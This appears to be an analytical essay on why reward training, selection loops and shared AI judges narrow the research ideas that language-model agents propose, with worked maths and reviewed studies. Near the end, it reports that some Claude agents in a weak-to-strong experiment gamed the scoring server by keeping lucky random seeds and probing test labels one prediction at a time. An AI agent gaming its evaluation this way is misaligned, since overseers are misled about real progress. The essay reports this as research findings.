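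But greater distance between texts doesn't necessarily mean more ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the number of dimensions over which the answers spread rose from 44 to 120. The effective number of ideas, as labelled by a language model, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified did fall, from 48% to about 35%. Ibrahim and colleagues measured diversity only with embeddings, so some of their gains may also be in wording or imagery rather than ideas.

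There is less evidence on research ideas, and it is less encouraging. The agent that wrote 4,000 ideas per topic had explicit instructions not to repeat itself, but about 95% of its ideas were duplicates. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the models' ideas still tended to connect existing work when the prompt was worded differently. Neither experiment gave the models personas or had them plan separate directions first, so a more elaborate prompt might produce more varied ideas.

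In one of the more successful methods in the product study, GPT-4o took a problem that a student had identified and proposed a different solution, which raised its diversity score to 0.739. Much of the added variety presumably came from the students' problems, so an agent that chooses its own research problems would need another source of that variety.

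## Why training on a reward narrows what a research agent proposes

The models described so far had no training on a research reward, yet their ideas already clustered in a few directions. Training on such a reward usually concentrates them further, partly because of the quantity that training maximises and partly because an agent gets feedback only on the proposals it samples.

### The objective and its optimum

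Suppose an agent's proposals fall into several research directions, and direction k has probability p_k and average reward r_k. The expected reward is

J = Σ p_k r_k

Because J is a weighted average of the rewards, it is highest when all the probability is on the direction with the highest reward. If several directions tie for the highest reward, any division of the probability among them gives the same J. An agent that proposes one high-reward idea a thousand times therefore gets the same J as an agent that proposes a thousand different ideas with that same reward.

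With a KL penalty of strength β and starting probabilities q_k, the objective becomes

J_β = Σ p_k r_k − β Σ p_k ln(p_k / q_k)

At the maximum, shifting a tiny amount of probability from one direction to another must leave J_β unchanged, which requires r_k − β ln(p_k / q_k) to have the same value for every direction. Solving for p_k gives

p_k = q_k exp(r_k / β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimum multiplies each starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. With β = 0.05, four directions with fairly similar rewards end up with very different shares:

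| Direction | Starting probability | Reward | exp(reward/β), relative to B | Probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 7.4 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.06 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.004 |

The effective number of directions falls from 3.6 to 1.7, while the expected reward rises only from 0.53 to 0.58. Direction D earns two-thirds of the best reward but loses 96% of its share. A penalty ten times as strong would keep the effective number at 3.4, and a penalty near zero would reduce it to 1. Developers usually stop training before the policy reaches its optimum, so the formula shows the direction of the change but may overstate its size.

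GRPO can also turn small differences in reward into a strong training signal, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Rewards of 0.501, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.499 give the same advantages as 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. In practice, proposals within one direction also differ in quality, and that variation would hide a preference as small as 0.001. But a judge's weak preference between directions can still shift a policy if it is consistent and large enough to stand out from the other variation in the judge's scores.

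### How sampling favours common directions

Directions B and C have the same reward, so B keeps its 3:2 lead over C at the optimum. Training without a KL penalty can separate equally good directions, as Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show for a simplified policy. Each outcome k has its own adjustable number z_k, and p_k is proportional to exp(z_k). Gradient ascent on J then changes z_k at the rate p_k a_k, where a_k is the outcome's reward minus the current average. For any two outcomes i and j,

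d/dt ln(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

If two outcomes have the same above-average reward, the more common one has the larger term, and its lead grows. Suppose two equally good directions start at 40% and 30%, and an inferior one starts at 30%. When the inferior direction has fallen to 1%, the other two are at 71% and 28% under the equation. If they had grown in proportion to their original shares, they would be at 57% and 42%.

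The equation in Sinha and colleagues' paper supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that maximising expected reward makes collapse unavoidable. If every outcome earns the same reward, each a_k is zero and the probabilities do not change. The probabilities of equally good outcomes diverge only while worse outcomes remain and lower the average reward. Among below-average outcomes, the more common one loses probability faster, so B's lead over C in the table would shrink at first. The simplified policy also gives each outcome its own parameter, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for all its proposals, so training on one idea can change the probability of others in ways the equation leaves out.

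The equation assumes that the policy learns from exact averages, but real training uses small samples. A direction the policy proposes 1% of the time appears in about 8% of groups of eight proposals. In the other groups it gets no direct reinforcement and tends to lose probability whenever another direction gains it, so it can disappear without ever receiving a poor reward. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove, again for an idealised policy, that as a correct solution becomes rare, both its chance of appearing in a sample and its expected contribution to the gradient approach zero.

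Their experiments come closest to isolating this effect, because every correct solution to a given puzzle or programming task earned the same reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three reinforcement learning algorithms on five kinds of task, using five random seeds. In 14 of the 15 combinations of algorithm and task, two correct outputs were less likely to differ after training than before. On the Python tasks, the number of held-out problems the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 to as few as 22.

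Even when all correct solutions earn the same reward, one approach can earn more on average than another if the model makes fewer mistakes with it. Still, the model's answers became less varied without the judge favoring any correct answer over another.

### Average and best results when experiments supply the reward

In many kinds of research, a laboratory can keep its best result and discard the rest, so it cares more about the maximum reward than the average. Training on expected reward can then favour the wrong policy. For example, an agent might make 128 proposals, half of them safe ideas that always score 0.45 and half ambitious ideas that score 0.60 a quarter of the time and zero otherwise. The average is 0.30 and the best score is almost certainly 0.60. If training leaves only the safe ideas, the average rises to 0.45 but the best score falls to 0.45.

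Si and colleagues observed something similar when they trained Qwen3-30B with GRPO on rewards from executed experiments. All proposals for a given task came from the same prompt, which contained the baseline code and a request to improve it. The group size was 256 for the mathematics task and 128 for training from scratch. Each experiment in the latter used eight processors, so one group occupied 1,024 processors. An idea that failed to run scored zero.

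Average reward rose on both tasks, from 0.253 to 0.343 after 40 rounds on mathematics and from 0.194 to 0.246 after 68 rounds on training from scratch. The best reward in each round fluctuated with no clear upward trend.

On the second task, the model converged on two ideas. One was to replace RMSNorm with LayerNorm, both standard methods of rescaling a network's internal values. The other was to average the network's parameters over successive checkpoints. These two ideas accounted for 51 of 128 proposals at the start and 119 at the end, which left far fewer chances of finding something better.

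The most likely cause of this narrowing is that simple ideas run more reliably. Si and colleagues found that, during the first 20 rounds, the 30% of ideas that followed the longest reasoning ran successfully less often than the 30% that followed the shortest. The model's reasoning quickly became shorter during training. When the team added a bonus for longer reasoning on the mathematics task, the reasoning stayed long but the training reward did not rise. They stopped that run early, so it only weakly supports their explanation.

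Fewer failures could account for the entire rise in average reward on the second task, even if the working ideas got no better. The unmodified baseline program had a prediction error of 3.255, which corresponds to a reward of 0.307. If every idea that ran had matched the baseline, an increase from 63% to 80% in the share of ideas that ran would have raised the average reward from 0.194 to 0.246. These percentages are only illustrative because the actual ideas varied in quality.

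The strength of this pressure toward simple ideas depends on the coding model. In the examples Si and colleagues examined, most failures involved complicated changes or software packages the system could not install. A more capable coding agent would fail less often on ambitious ideas, which would reduce the advantage of simple ones, but the ideas that run would still earn different rewards.

The two surviving ideas may have been good ones. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for improvements to the same program with earlier results in its prompt but no change to its parameters. Its best recipe, which included averaged checkpoints and several architectural changes, reached a target error in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 for the baseline. The best human solution took 2.1 minutes. Qwen had therefore converged on two ideas while much larger improvements were still possible,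 though it may not have been capable of proposing them.

The evidence on diversity is narrower than the evidence on reward. Si and colleagues noticed the two common ideas by reading the proposals, then counted them. They report this count for one model on one task, and it doesn't show how varied the remaining nine proposals were.

### Rewards that differ between method families

Zou and colleagues used a trained verifier as the judge, so no code had to run during training. Their main public test uses the history of the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B, first learned to imitate past changes to the contest code and then had 50 steps of GRPO training. The team compared its proposals before and after GRPO on 28 held-out prompts, with eight proposals per prompt.

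After GRPO, the eight proposals for a prompt covered an average of 3.0 method families, down from 3.7, and the largest family supplied an average of 5.1 of the eight, up from 3.9. The wording of the proposals changed little. Measures of word choice and uncertainty about the next token fell by 2% to 8%, while measures of method families moved by 18% to 29%.

The change was greater across prompts than within them. The largest family's share of all proposals rose from 41.5% to 62.1%, while the average share of the largest family within each prompt rose from 49% to 63%. The two figures after training can be this close only if nearly every prompt had the same leading family, which was changes to the attention mechanism. Before training, the gap was wider because the leading family varied more from prompt to prompt, so training made the choice of method depend less on the problem.

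To explain the shift, Zou and colleagues divide a proposal's advantage into two parts. If μ_c is the average reward of family c, and bars denote averages over the group, then

Aᵢ = [(rᵢ − μ_c) − (r̄ − μ̄)] / σ + (μ_c − μ̄) / σ

The first term compares the proposal with the average for its family, and the second compares its family with the other families in the group. Suppose attention ideas average 0.60 and optimizer ideas average 0.50. An attention idea that scores 0.57 is below its family's average, but it gets a higher advantage than an optimizer idea that scores 0.55, which is above its family's average. As training continues, the policy produces more attention ideas of every quality.

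Zou and colleagues describe the second term as a source of unearned advantage. The algebra doesn't fully support this, because μ_c includes real differences in quality as well as any bias in the verifier. If attention changes do give larger gains, a higher average reward for them is correct. The team ruled out one other explanation, that the policy had seen more examples of some families, by balancing the families in the training data, which left the concentration largely unchanged.

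They also tested whether a more accurate verifier would help. They took a single verifier and added different amounts of random noise to its scores, keeping the policy, the data and the training settings the same. Accuracy here means how often the verifier correctly ranks two past changes by their actual gains, so 50% would be chance:

| Verifier's ranking accuracy | Largest family's share after training |
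|---|---|
| 55% | 49.1% |
| 67% | 58.8% |
| 83% | 62.5% |

A more accurate verifier was thus followed by more concentration. GRPO's formula may explain this. Noise increases σ, so a given difference between two families' average rewards produces a smaller difference in advantage. Removing the noise makes the policy respond more strongly to whatever differences the verifier has learned. Developers therefore can't assume that improving a judge's accuracy will keep an agent's proposals varied.

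However, all three verifiers had the same underlying preferences, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a verifier were more accurate because it had learned something new, such as when a neglected family tends to work. Such a verifier could raise the rewards of rare ideas and make the proposals more varied.

The result with the least accurate verifier doesn't establish how much concentration occurs with almost no useful signal, because the starting share is unclear. If the largest family's share started at 41.5%, its rise to 49.1% would be mostly due to sampling and chance. But 49.1% is also that family's average share within a prompt before training. If the noise experiment used that measure, the least accurate verifier caused no concentration.

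Unlike in the experiment by Si and colleagues, the best score rose after GRPO on held-out prompts from the contest track used for training. The average rose too. The best score was taken from only eight proposals, so a general rise in quality would usually raise it, whereas the best of 128 depends more on rare successes. The verifier that scored the proposals had also supplied the training reward, so the gains may partly reflect a better fit to what it scores highly. On a second contest track not used for training, the best score barely changed and the average fell slightly.

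This test used a very small model, and the main figures come from one random seed, though Zou and colleagues report that their conclusions held across five seeds. The effect was weaker in a second public test, in which Qwen3-1.7B proposed ways to speed up the Rust compiler. GRPO raised the largest family's share from 23.3% to 26.2%. The size of the effect evidently depends a good deal on the task, the model or the verifier.

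### Narrowing with no change to the model

Selection can narrow research even if nobody trains the agent. In the loops that He and colleagues studied, the proposing model's parameters never changed. Claude Opus 4.7 was given a summary of the loop's history and proposed edits. Each edit had to improve a chosen metric by more than a noise threshold in a run of up to five minutes.

When edits were clustered by purpose, the number of active clusters fell by 50% to 70% over 500 iterations across four tasks, while the code changes remained about as different from one another as before. Late edits could be repetitive. In one run, the loop lengthened the learning rate's warm-up from 200 steps to 240 at iteration 257, then shortened it to 220 at iteration 289. On a reasoning task, 61% of late edits were variants of two ideas.

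He and colleagues propose a feedback process to explain this. The model starts with a bias toward common kinds of edit, such as adjusting the learning rate. These edits tend to produce small but reliable gains, so they pass the threshold more often than ambitious changes, which frequently make the program worse. The accepted edits then enter the history, and the model imitates them.

Suppose four families start with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the loop accepts 30%, 15%, 15% and 5% of their respective edits. The accepted edits will be divided 60%, 22.5%, 15% and 2.5%. If the model copied that mix in its next set of proposals and the acceptance rates stayed the same, the first family would supply 76% of the next accepted edits and the last about 0.5%. After t rounds, family k's share would be proportional to

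q_k α_kᵗ = q_k exp(t ln α_k)

where α_k is its acceptance rate. This has the same form as the KL-penalised optimum, with ln α_k in place of the reward and 1/t in place of β. Each additional round has the same effect as weakening the penalty. A real model doesn't copy its history so exactly, and its original preferences still influence every proposal, so actual narrowing should be slower.

Some of the evidence fits this account. Raising the model's sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.2, which makes word choice more random, barely increased the variety of mechanisms. In a single run of 1,000 iterations on training a model to follow instructions, the effective number of mechanisms fell to about 2.6, compared with 3.3 at iteration 300 in the main runs. Loops with GPT-5.2 and Llama-3.3-70B also narrowed, so the effect isn't limited to Claude.

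Blocking near-repeats of recent edits preserved more clusters than favouring neglected categories, the opposite of what He and colleagues expected. The number of clusters fell by an average of 39% with blocking and 46% with favouring neglected categories, compared with 68% in the unmodified loop. Imitation of recent edits may therefore matter more than their account suggests. However, the comparison somewhat favours blocking, because the blocking rule and the cluster count both rely on text embeddings, so the rule acts almost directly on what the team measured.

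Proposals may also narrow because a loop runs out of some kinds of edit. It can replace a normalisation layer only once, but it can keep adjusting the learning rate for as long as it runs. Late edits could be repetitive because the larger improvements are already in the program. This probably explains only some of the narrowing, since a modified loop that kept its proposals varied gained nearly as much on the chosen metric and more on other tests.

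Those other tests also show that much of the unmodified loop's progress was specific to its metric. By iteration 300, its gains on that metric were 2.0 to 2.6 times its gains on held-out evaluations. On the reasoning task, for example, accuracy rose by 11.7 percentage points on the loop's own test and by about 4.5 points on each of two others.

A real improvement in one skill may also transfer only partly to a test of another, so He and colleagues measured how much transfer to expect. On average, 93% of the gain carried over for twelve edits from published recipes that were known to work, compared with 11% for eight edits they had designed to improve only the loop's metric. Low transfer is therefore a reasonable sign that an edit has exploited the metric.

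Hundreds of rounds of adaptive proposals added a lot to the measured score but very little to held-out performance, compared with a loop that chose at random from 200 edits the model had suggested at the start. On the reasoning task's own metric, the random loop gained 5.6 points, less than half the adaptive loop's gain. But 74% of the random loop's gain carried over, giving it a held-out gain of about 4.1 points, compared with about 4.4 for the adaptive loop. The two held-out gains were nearly identical on training from scratch, and on the remaining two tasks the adaptive loop did better by less than a point.

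Narrowing may not have caused the poor transfer, since both could result from selecting edits on one metric for a long time. When He and colleagues had the loop undo its work whenever held-out performance lagged too far behind, the share of the gain that carried over rose from 44% to 67%, but the number of clusters still fell by 55%. A loop can evidently get better at avoiding useless edits while its proposals remain narrow.

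### When concentration is correct learning

An agent that learns anything about research will stop proposing some ideas. If ten experiments show that a method fails, an agent that keeps proposing it as often as before has learned nothing from them, however varied its output. Good training should concentrate an agent's proposals when one direction is better, the judge has measured this correctly, and the agent will face similar problems in future.

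The three research experiments fall short of that standard to different degrees. In the test by Si and colleagues, avoiding code that crashes was sensible given the reward, but runs often failed more because of the coding model's limits than because of the idea. The gains in the experiment by He and colleagues mostly failed to transfer, which makes it unlikely that the loop had found the best kinds of edit.

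The speedrun results are more ambiguous. Attention changes were common among the contest's successful improvements, so it was reasonable for the policy to propose them often. But on only 5 of 23 prompts after GRPO, down from 9 before, did its top-ranked proposal belong to a family that had produced an accepted improvement. In one case, the contestants' next improvement was to add weight decay, a basic optimizer technique, which saved about four minutes. Before GRPO, one of the policy's eight proposals was an optimizer change. Afterwards, none was, and five concerned attention. With only 23 prompts, the drop from 9 to 5 could be partly chance, but it is no evidence that the policy learned to choose better.

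A correct ranking of research directions can become outdated as a laboratory uses up the best ideas in the direction it favours. Zou and colleagues simulated this by giving each method family a fixed stock of gains, taken from the contest's history. In each of 30 rounds, they picked a family according to the trained policy's probabilities and used up its next gain. The GRPO policy spent an average of nine rounds on families with no gains left. The simulation exaggerates the problem somewhat, since a real agent would see that its recent attempts had failed and might also find gains that no contestant had found.

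Expected reward also doesn't measure how proposals complement each other. Suppose direction A has a 50% chance of success, direction B has an independent 40% chance, and a laboratory can fund two projects. If two projects in A would succeed or fail together, funding both gives a 50% chance of at least one success, while funding one project in each direction gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 70%. But the average reward per project is 0.50 for two projects in A and only 0.45 for the mixed pair, so training on individual rewards favours choosing A twice, even though the judge has estimated both chances correctly.

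## What changes when many agents share one judge

One agent that narrows to a single research direction does little harm if other agents cover the rest. That coverage depends partly on whether the same judge rewards all the agents.

### From one narrow agent to a narrow population

Suppose judge j's average score for proposals in direction k is

s_jk = m_k + b_jk

where m_k is the direction's true merit and b_jk is the judge's leaning, the amount by which it overrates or underrates that direction. The formula leaves out random errors on individual proposals, which mostly cancel over thousands of training samples. A leaning doesn't cancel, because it pushes every comparison the same way.

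A judge might overrate direction A by 0.1 relative to an equally good direction B. Ten agents each start by proposing A and B equally often. At the KL-penalised optimum with β = 0.05, training on this judge multiplies an agent's odds of choosing A by exp(0.1/0.05), or 7.4, so the agent proposes A 88% of the time. If all ten agents train on this judge, the effective number of directions in their pooled proposals is only 1.4. If each agent has its own judge, and five judges overrate A while five overrate B by the same amount, each agent is just as narrow, but A and B remain equally common in the pool. Independent judges may not split exactly five to five, but the chance that all ten favour the same direction is only 0.2%.

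Sharing a judge doesn't change how much work each direction gets on average. Suppose ten agents choose between directions A and B, A is better, each judge has a 70% chance of favouring A, and every agent follows its judge. On average, seven agents work on A whether or not they share a judge. But there is a 30% chance that nobody works on A if they share one, compared with about six in a million if each agent has its own independent judge. With independent judges, though, three of the ten agents typically work on B, so a laboratory that is nearly certain its judge is right might reasonably prefer to have all its agents share it.

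### Averaging judges and assigning them

A developer with ten judges could average their scores into one reward for every agent, or assign a different judge to each agent. Averaging does reduce the leaning. If the judges' leanings have the same variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation ρ, the average of n judges has a leaning with variance

σ² [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n = σ² / n_eff, where n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

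The quantity n_eff is the effective number of judges. Ten independent judges count as ten, ten identical judges count as one, and ten judges with a correlation of 0.39 count as 2.2. The table applies this to the example above, with 0.1 as the typical leaning of a single judge:

| Source of the reward | Each agent's split (%) | Effective directions in the pool | The same, with almost no KL penalty |
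|---|---|---|---|
| One judge for all agents | 88/12 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Average of ten independent judges | 65/35 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Average of ten judges with correlation 0.39 | 79/21 | 1.7 | 1 |
| A different judge for each agent, five leaning each way | 88/12 or 12/88 | 2 | 2 |

Averaging the judges' scores keeps the pool fairly varied as long as the KL penalty holds the agents near their starting models. But it gives every agent the same target, so with almost no penalty, even a small bias left in the average pushes them all in the same direction. Averaging also reduces noise in the scores, and a less noisy verifier led to more concentration in the speedrun experiment by Zou and colleagues.

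None of the studies cited here trains several agents and varies how many judges they share, so the table is a prediction. A direct test would train the same ten agents against one judge, against the average score of ten judges, and against a separate judge for each agent, then compare the pooled proposals from each setup.

A hiring simulation shows how assigning different models to different firms can change outcomes, even without any training. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), language models ranked 60 résumés for the same job description, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. When every firm used the same model, 75% of applicants got no interview anywhere. With twenty different models, about 20% got none. Twenty unrelated rankings would leave out only 0.3%. Using different models therefore gave interviews to most of the applicants a single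 model would have excluded, though far fewer than independent rankings would have. Some of the remaining 20% may have been unsuited to the job.

### Whether separate judges lean independently

There is less reason to assign judges if they all share the same biases. Kim and colleagues also compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often, even after accounting for shared developers.

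Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ_p = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_obs is the probability that two models give the same answer, and c_exp is the probability that two independent models with the same accuracies would do so. Like Cohen's kappa, the measure is 0 when agreement is at chance level. The measure rose with capability, even for models from different developers.

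In one experiment, nine models marked other models' written answers without an answer key. Each gave higher marks to models that resembled it, and the correlation between resemblance and marks remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. A research agent might therefore earn reward for sharing its judge's mistakes.

Other studies measure the correlation between judges' errors directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 combinations of model and prompt in a project on labelling e-commerce data. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models pick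 the better of two responses.

| Judges | Mean error correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five small open-weight models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
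| Six frontier and five open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

If judges' leanings between research directions were as correlated as the frontier models' errors, assigning different judges to different agents would often fail to preserve diversity. For normally distributed leanings with a correlation of 0.5, every split of ten judges between directions A and B is equally likely, from 10–0 to 0–10. The chance that all ten favour the same direction is then 2 in 11, or 18%, compared with 0.2% if their leanings were independent.

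However, errors on test questions are only a rough guide to leanings. The correlation of 0.56 could be partly due to wrong labels. The three frontier models matched the labels on 91% to 93% of pairs, so if even a few percent of the labels were wrong, a large part of the models' apparent errors would be cases where all three correctly disagreed with the label. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels only on the open-weight models, which make many more errors of their own.

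The low correlations, by contrast, may understate how alike the open-weight judges' leanings are. These models were right on only about 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%, so many of their errors were probably close to random. Random errors lower the measured correlation but mostly cancel during training. Errors by frontier judges and errors by open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07, but for the same reason this doesn't establish that the two groups would favour different research.

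A developer who wanted different judges would gain little by rewording one judge's instructions. In the main set of open-weight judges, those with the same style of prompt were no more correlated than those with different styles. Training a second copy of a judge from a new random seed added only 0.11 to the effective number. It is less clear whether using judges from different companies would help. *SynthAVE* found a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, but Hossain and colleagues found 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models.

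### Shared tastes in research

In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave eight models the goal and results of a machine-learning project and asked which of two directions the project should pursue next. The project's authors had recommended one direction, and the other was a plausible one from a similar paper. Each model saw all 80 pairs in both orders. A model counted as stably diverging from the project's authors if it chose the other direction both times.

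Stable divergence occurred in 169 of the 640 combinations of model and pair, or 26%. If the models had diverged independently at that rate, any two of them would both have diverged on about 7% of the pairs. On average, two models both diverged on 15.6% of the pairs, a correlation of roughly 0.44. At least four of the eight models diverged on 24 of the 80 pairs, compared with about 11 expected by chance.

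This is close to what a judge does when it compares research directions, and the correlation is in the same range as in the error studies. But the models might agree because the alternative was better. In a small pilot, ten people chose the alternative in 39% of their decisions, so the authors' recommendation was a poor standard of correctness. Some of the correlation is therefore probably agreement about merit, which the model above counts as m_k, not as leaning.

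The preferences were also fairly stable. Trehan and Chopra repeated the diverging cases with four changes to the prompt, such as removing the research goal or asking the models to predict the researchers' own choice. Between 67% and 81% of the divergences remained. One frequent pattern was a preference for scaling or generalising a method over developing its applications, though the study did not adjust for how often each kind of choice was offered. All the choices were between next steps for one project, so the study doesn't show whether models would agree on a choice between interpretability and scalable oversight.

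### What the theory of algorithmic monoculture adds

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies shared judges in hiring. It defines algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In its model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate ranking that both share. If both use the shared ranking, the second firm gets that ranking's second choice. If the second firm used its own ranking instead, it would usually get that ranking's first choice, which draws on information the first firm didn't use.

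"Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one candidate from the same pool, using either a shared ranking or a private one. It proves that, under two conditions on the rankings, some shared ranking is more accurate than the private ones and each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does. Yet when both firms use it, their two hires are worse in total than if both had used private rankings. By analogy, a developer who chose the most accurate judge for each agent separately could end up with a worse set of projects than if the agents had used different, less accurate judges.

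Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, look at the candidates' side. They call it outcome homogenisation when the same people fail with every decision-maker, and they measure it as

H = P(all k decision-makers fail the person) / Π P(decision-maker i fails the person)

The ratio H would be 1 if failures were independent, and it can also be applied to research directions. If three judges each wrongly reject 20% of good directions, independent judges would all reject the same good direction 0.8% of the time. Three copies of one judge would do so 20% of the time, so H = 20% / 0.8% = 25.

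Bommasani and colleagues expected systems with shared components to have more homogeneous outcomes. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably had this effect, but building on the same pretrained model had mixed results. Outcomes were more alike when developers trained only a small classifier on top of the model than when they fine-tuned the model itself. How much near-copies of a judge differ may therefore depend on how developers adapt them, although these experiments concerned classification errors and not research.

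Later work is less critical of monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) simulated firms that average their separate estimates of each candidate into one shared ranking. This produced slightly better hires than letting each firm use its own estimate. The result seems to contradict the case for assigning judges, but it depends on the fact that two firms can't hire the same person, so they have to move down the shared list. A thousand research agents could all choose the top direction. Averaging would be much safer if the laboratory limited the number of agents per direction.

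Hedden and Raghavan also analyse a setting without that limit, in which people repeatedly choose between two options with unknown success rates and always take the one that has done better so far. Under monoculture everyone sees the same record of results, while under polyculture separate groups keep separate records. Given enough time, monoculture is more likely to leave society unable to tell which option is better. An unlucky run of early results can make everyone abandon the better option, whereas with separate records some group will probably keep trying it. A small amount of random choice, or enough people with different preferences, can prevent this.

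The theorem applies imperfectly to research agents because it concerns shared results, and a training judge may never learn from results. A fixed judge with a mistaken bias could do worse than a shared record of results, since evidence would never correct it.

In markets, competition limits the damage from a shared algorithm, because a firm gains by finding good candidates whom its rivals' algorithm overlooks. Hedden and Raghavan report that if firms can choose their own ranking methods, the best possible total welfare is at most twice what they achieve. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models. By contrast, a research agent in training can't switch to another judge, and it gains nothing from working on a neglected direction unless the reward includes a bonus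 for doing so.

### What weakens the effect

Prompts that fix the research direction can remove the effect of a judge's bias toward one direction. Suppose one agent's prompt allows only interpretability projects and another's allows only scalable oversight. A judge that adds 0.1 to every interpretability project's score also adds 0.1 to the average of each GRPO group for that prompt, so no advantage changes. The bias changes advantages only where the prompt leaves the choice of direction open. It could still reduce diversity outside training if, for instance, the laboratory gave more processors to the agents with the highest scores.

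Writing a separate rubric for each goal only partly prevents the loss of diversity. In the rubric training by Goel and colleagues, the ten specific criteria can favour one method for one goal and a different method for the next, so their biases partly cancel across thousands of goals. The biases of the common grader and the seven general guidelines don't cancel, because every goal shares them. A hundred agents given the same goal would also all train towards the same ten criteria, because the rubric doesn't vary by agent.

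Agents trained from different starting models keep some variety if the KL penalty is strong enough. Suppose one agent starts out proposing A 80% of the time and another 20% of the time. With the judge and penalty from the first example, training raises these shares to 97% and 65%. The agents still differ, but A's share of the pool rises from 50% to 81%. Without a penalty, both would end up always proposing A. The initial differences may also be small, because models from different companies start out with similar motivations for their research ideas.

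A judge that scored directions A and B equally would not push agents toward either one. Each agent could still narrow its choices through sampling, as models did when all correct answers earned the same reward. Agents that started near an even split might drift to different sides by chance, so the population would stay varied. Copies of a model that clearly favoured one direction at the start would tend to drift the same way.

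Two research directions will probably rarely have exactly the same average score, even under a coarse rubric. A rubric with ten criteria scores proposals in steps of 0.1, so many individual proposals will tie. But if proposals in direction A meet one criterion slightly more often than those in direction B, and the others equally often, A has the higher average, and training on that rubric pushes every agent towards A.

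## What happened when parallel agents worked on alignment problems

In two experiments from Anthropic's fellowship programme, teams of Claude agents worked on an alignment problem and tried to improve a shared experimental score, which served as the judge. Each agent saw its own scores and could read what the others had found. The scores never changed the agents' weights, so any convergence came from some mixture of the model's existing preferences and what it read during the run. Neither experiment measures the further pressure that reinforcement learning on the same score would add.

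### Learning from a weak teacher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) described nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents working on weak-to-strong supervision. The problem imitates scalable oversight, with a weak model in place of the human supervisor. The weak model makes some mistakes when it labels training examples, and a strong model has to learn the task from those labels without learning the mistakes. The weak model was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the strong model was Qwen3-4B-Base, which is about eight times larger. For most of the work, the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

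The score was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 75% of the time has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents could propose ideas, run experiments, submit predictions to a server that returned the PGR, post findings on a forum and copy one another's code. After five days and 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000, their best method reached 0.97.

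That figure is probably somewhat inflated. The agents could submit as often as they liked, and some tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best by luck. Others worked out the correct labels of individual test examples by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic disqualified entries it caught gaming the evaluation, but the best of many scored attempts will still tend to look better than it is.

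The team of agents that reached 0.97 worked in what Wen and colleagues call the directed condition. In their description, quoted in Clark's *Import AI 454* (2026), a person gave each agent a different research direction that was "very ambiguous and short", such as combining weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one agent started by using interpretability tools and another by reweighting the training data. A second team of nine agents, in the undirected condition, had no assigned research directions.

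To track variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort each idea into one of eleven method families, including self-training, ensembling and data filtering. They calculated the entropy across the agents active at each step. Nine agents can cover at most nine families at once, so the maximum entropy is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. This measures diversity across the population at one moment, not within each agent.

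The undirected agents soon concentrated on a few families of methods, especially self-training, in which the student learns from its own predictions. The directed agents stayed more spread out, improved faster and finished with a higher score. The undirected team still scored almost triple the human baseline, according to Anthropic, which puts its result a little below 0.69.

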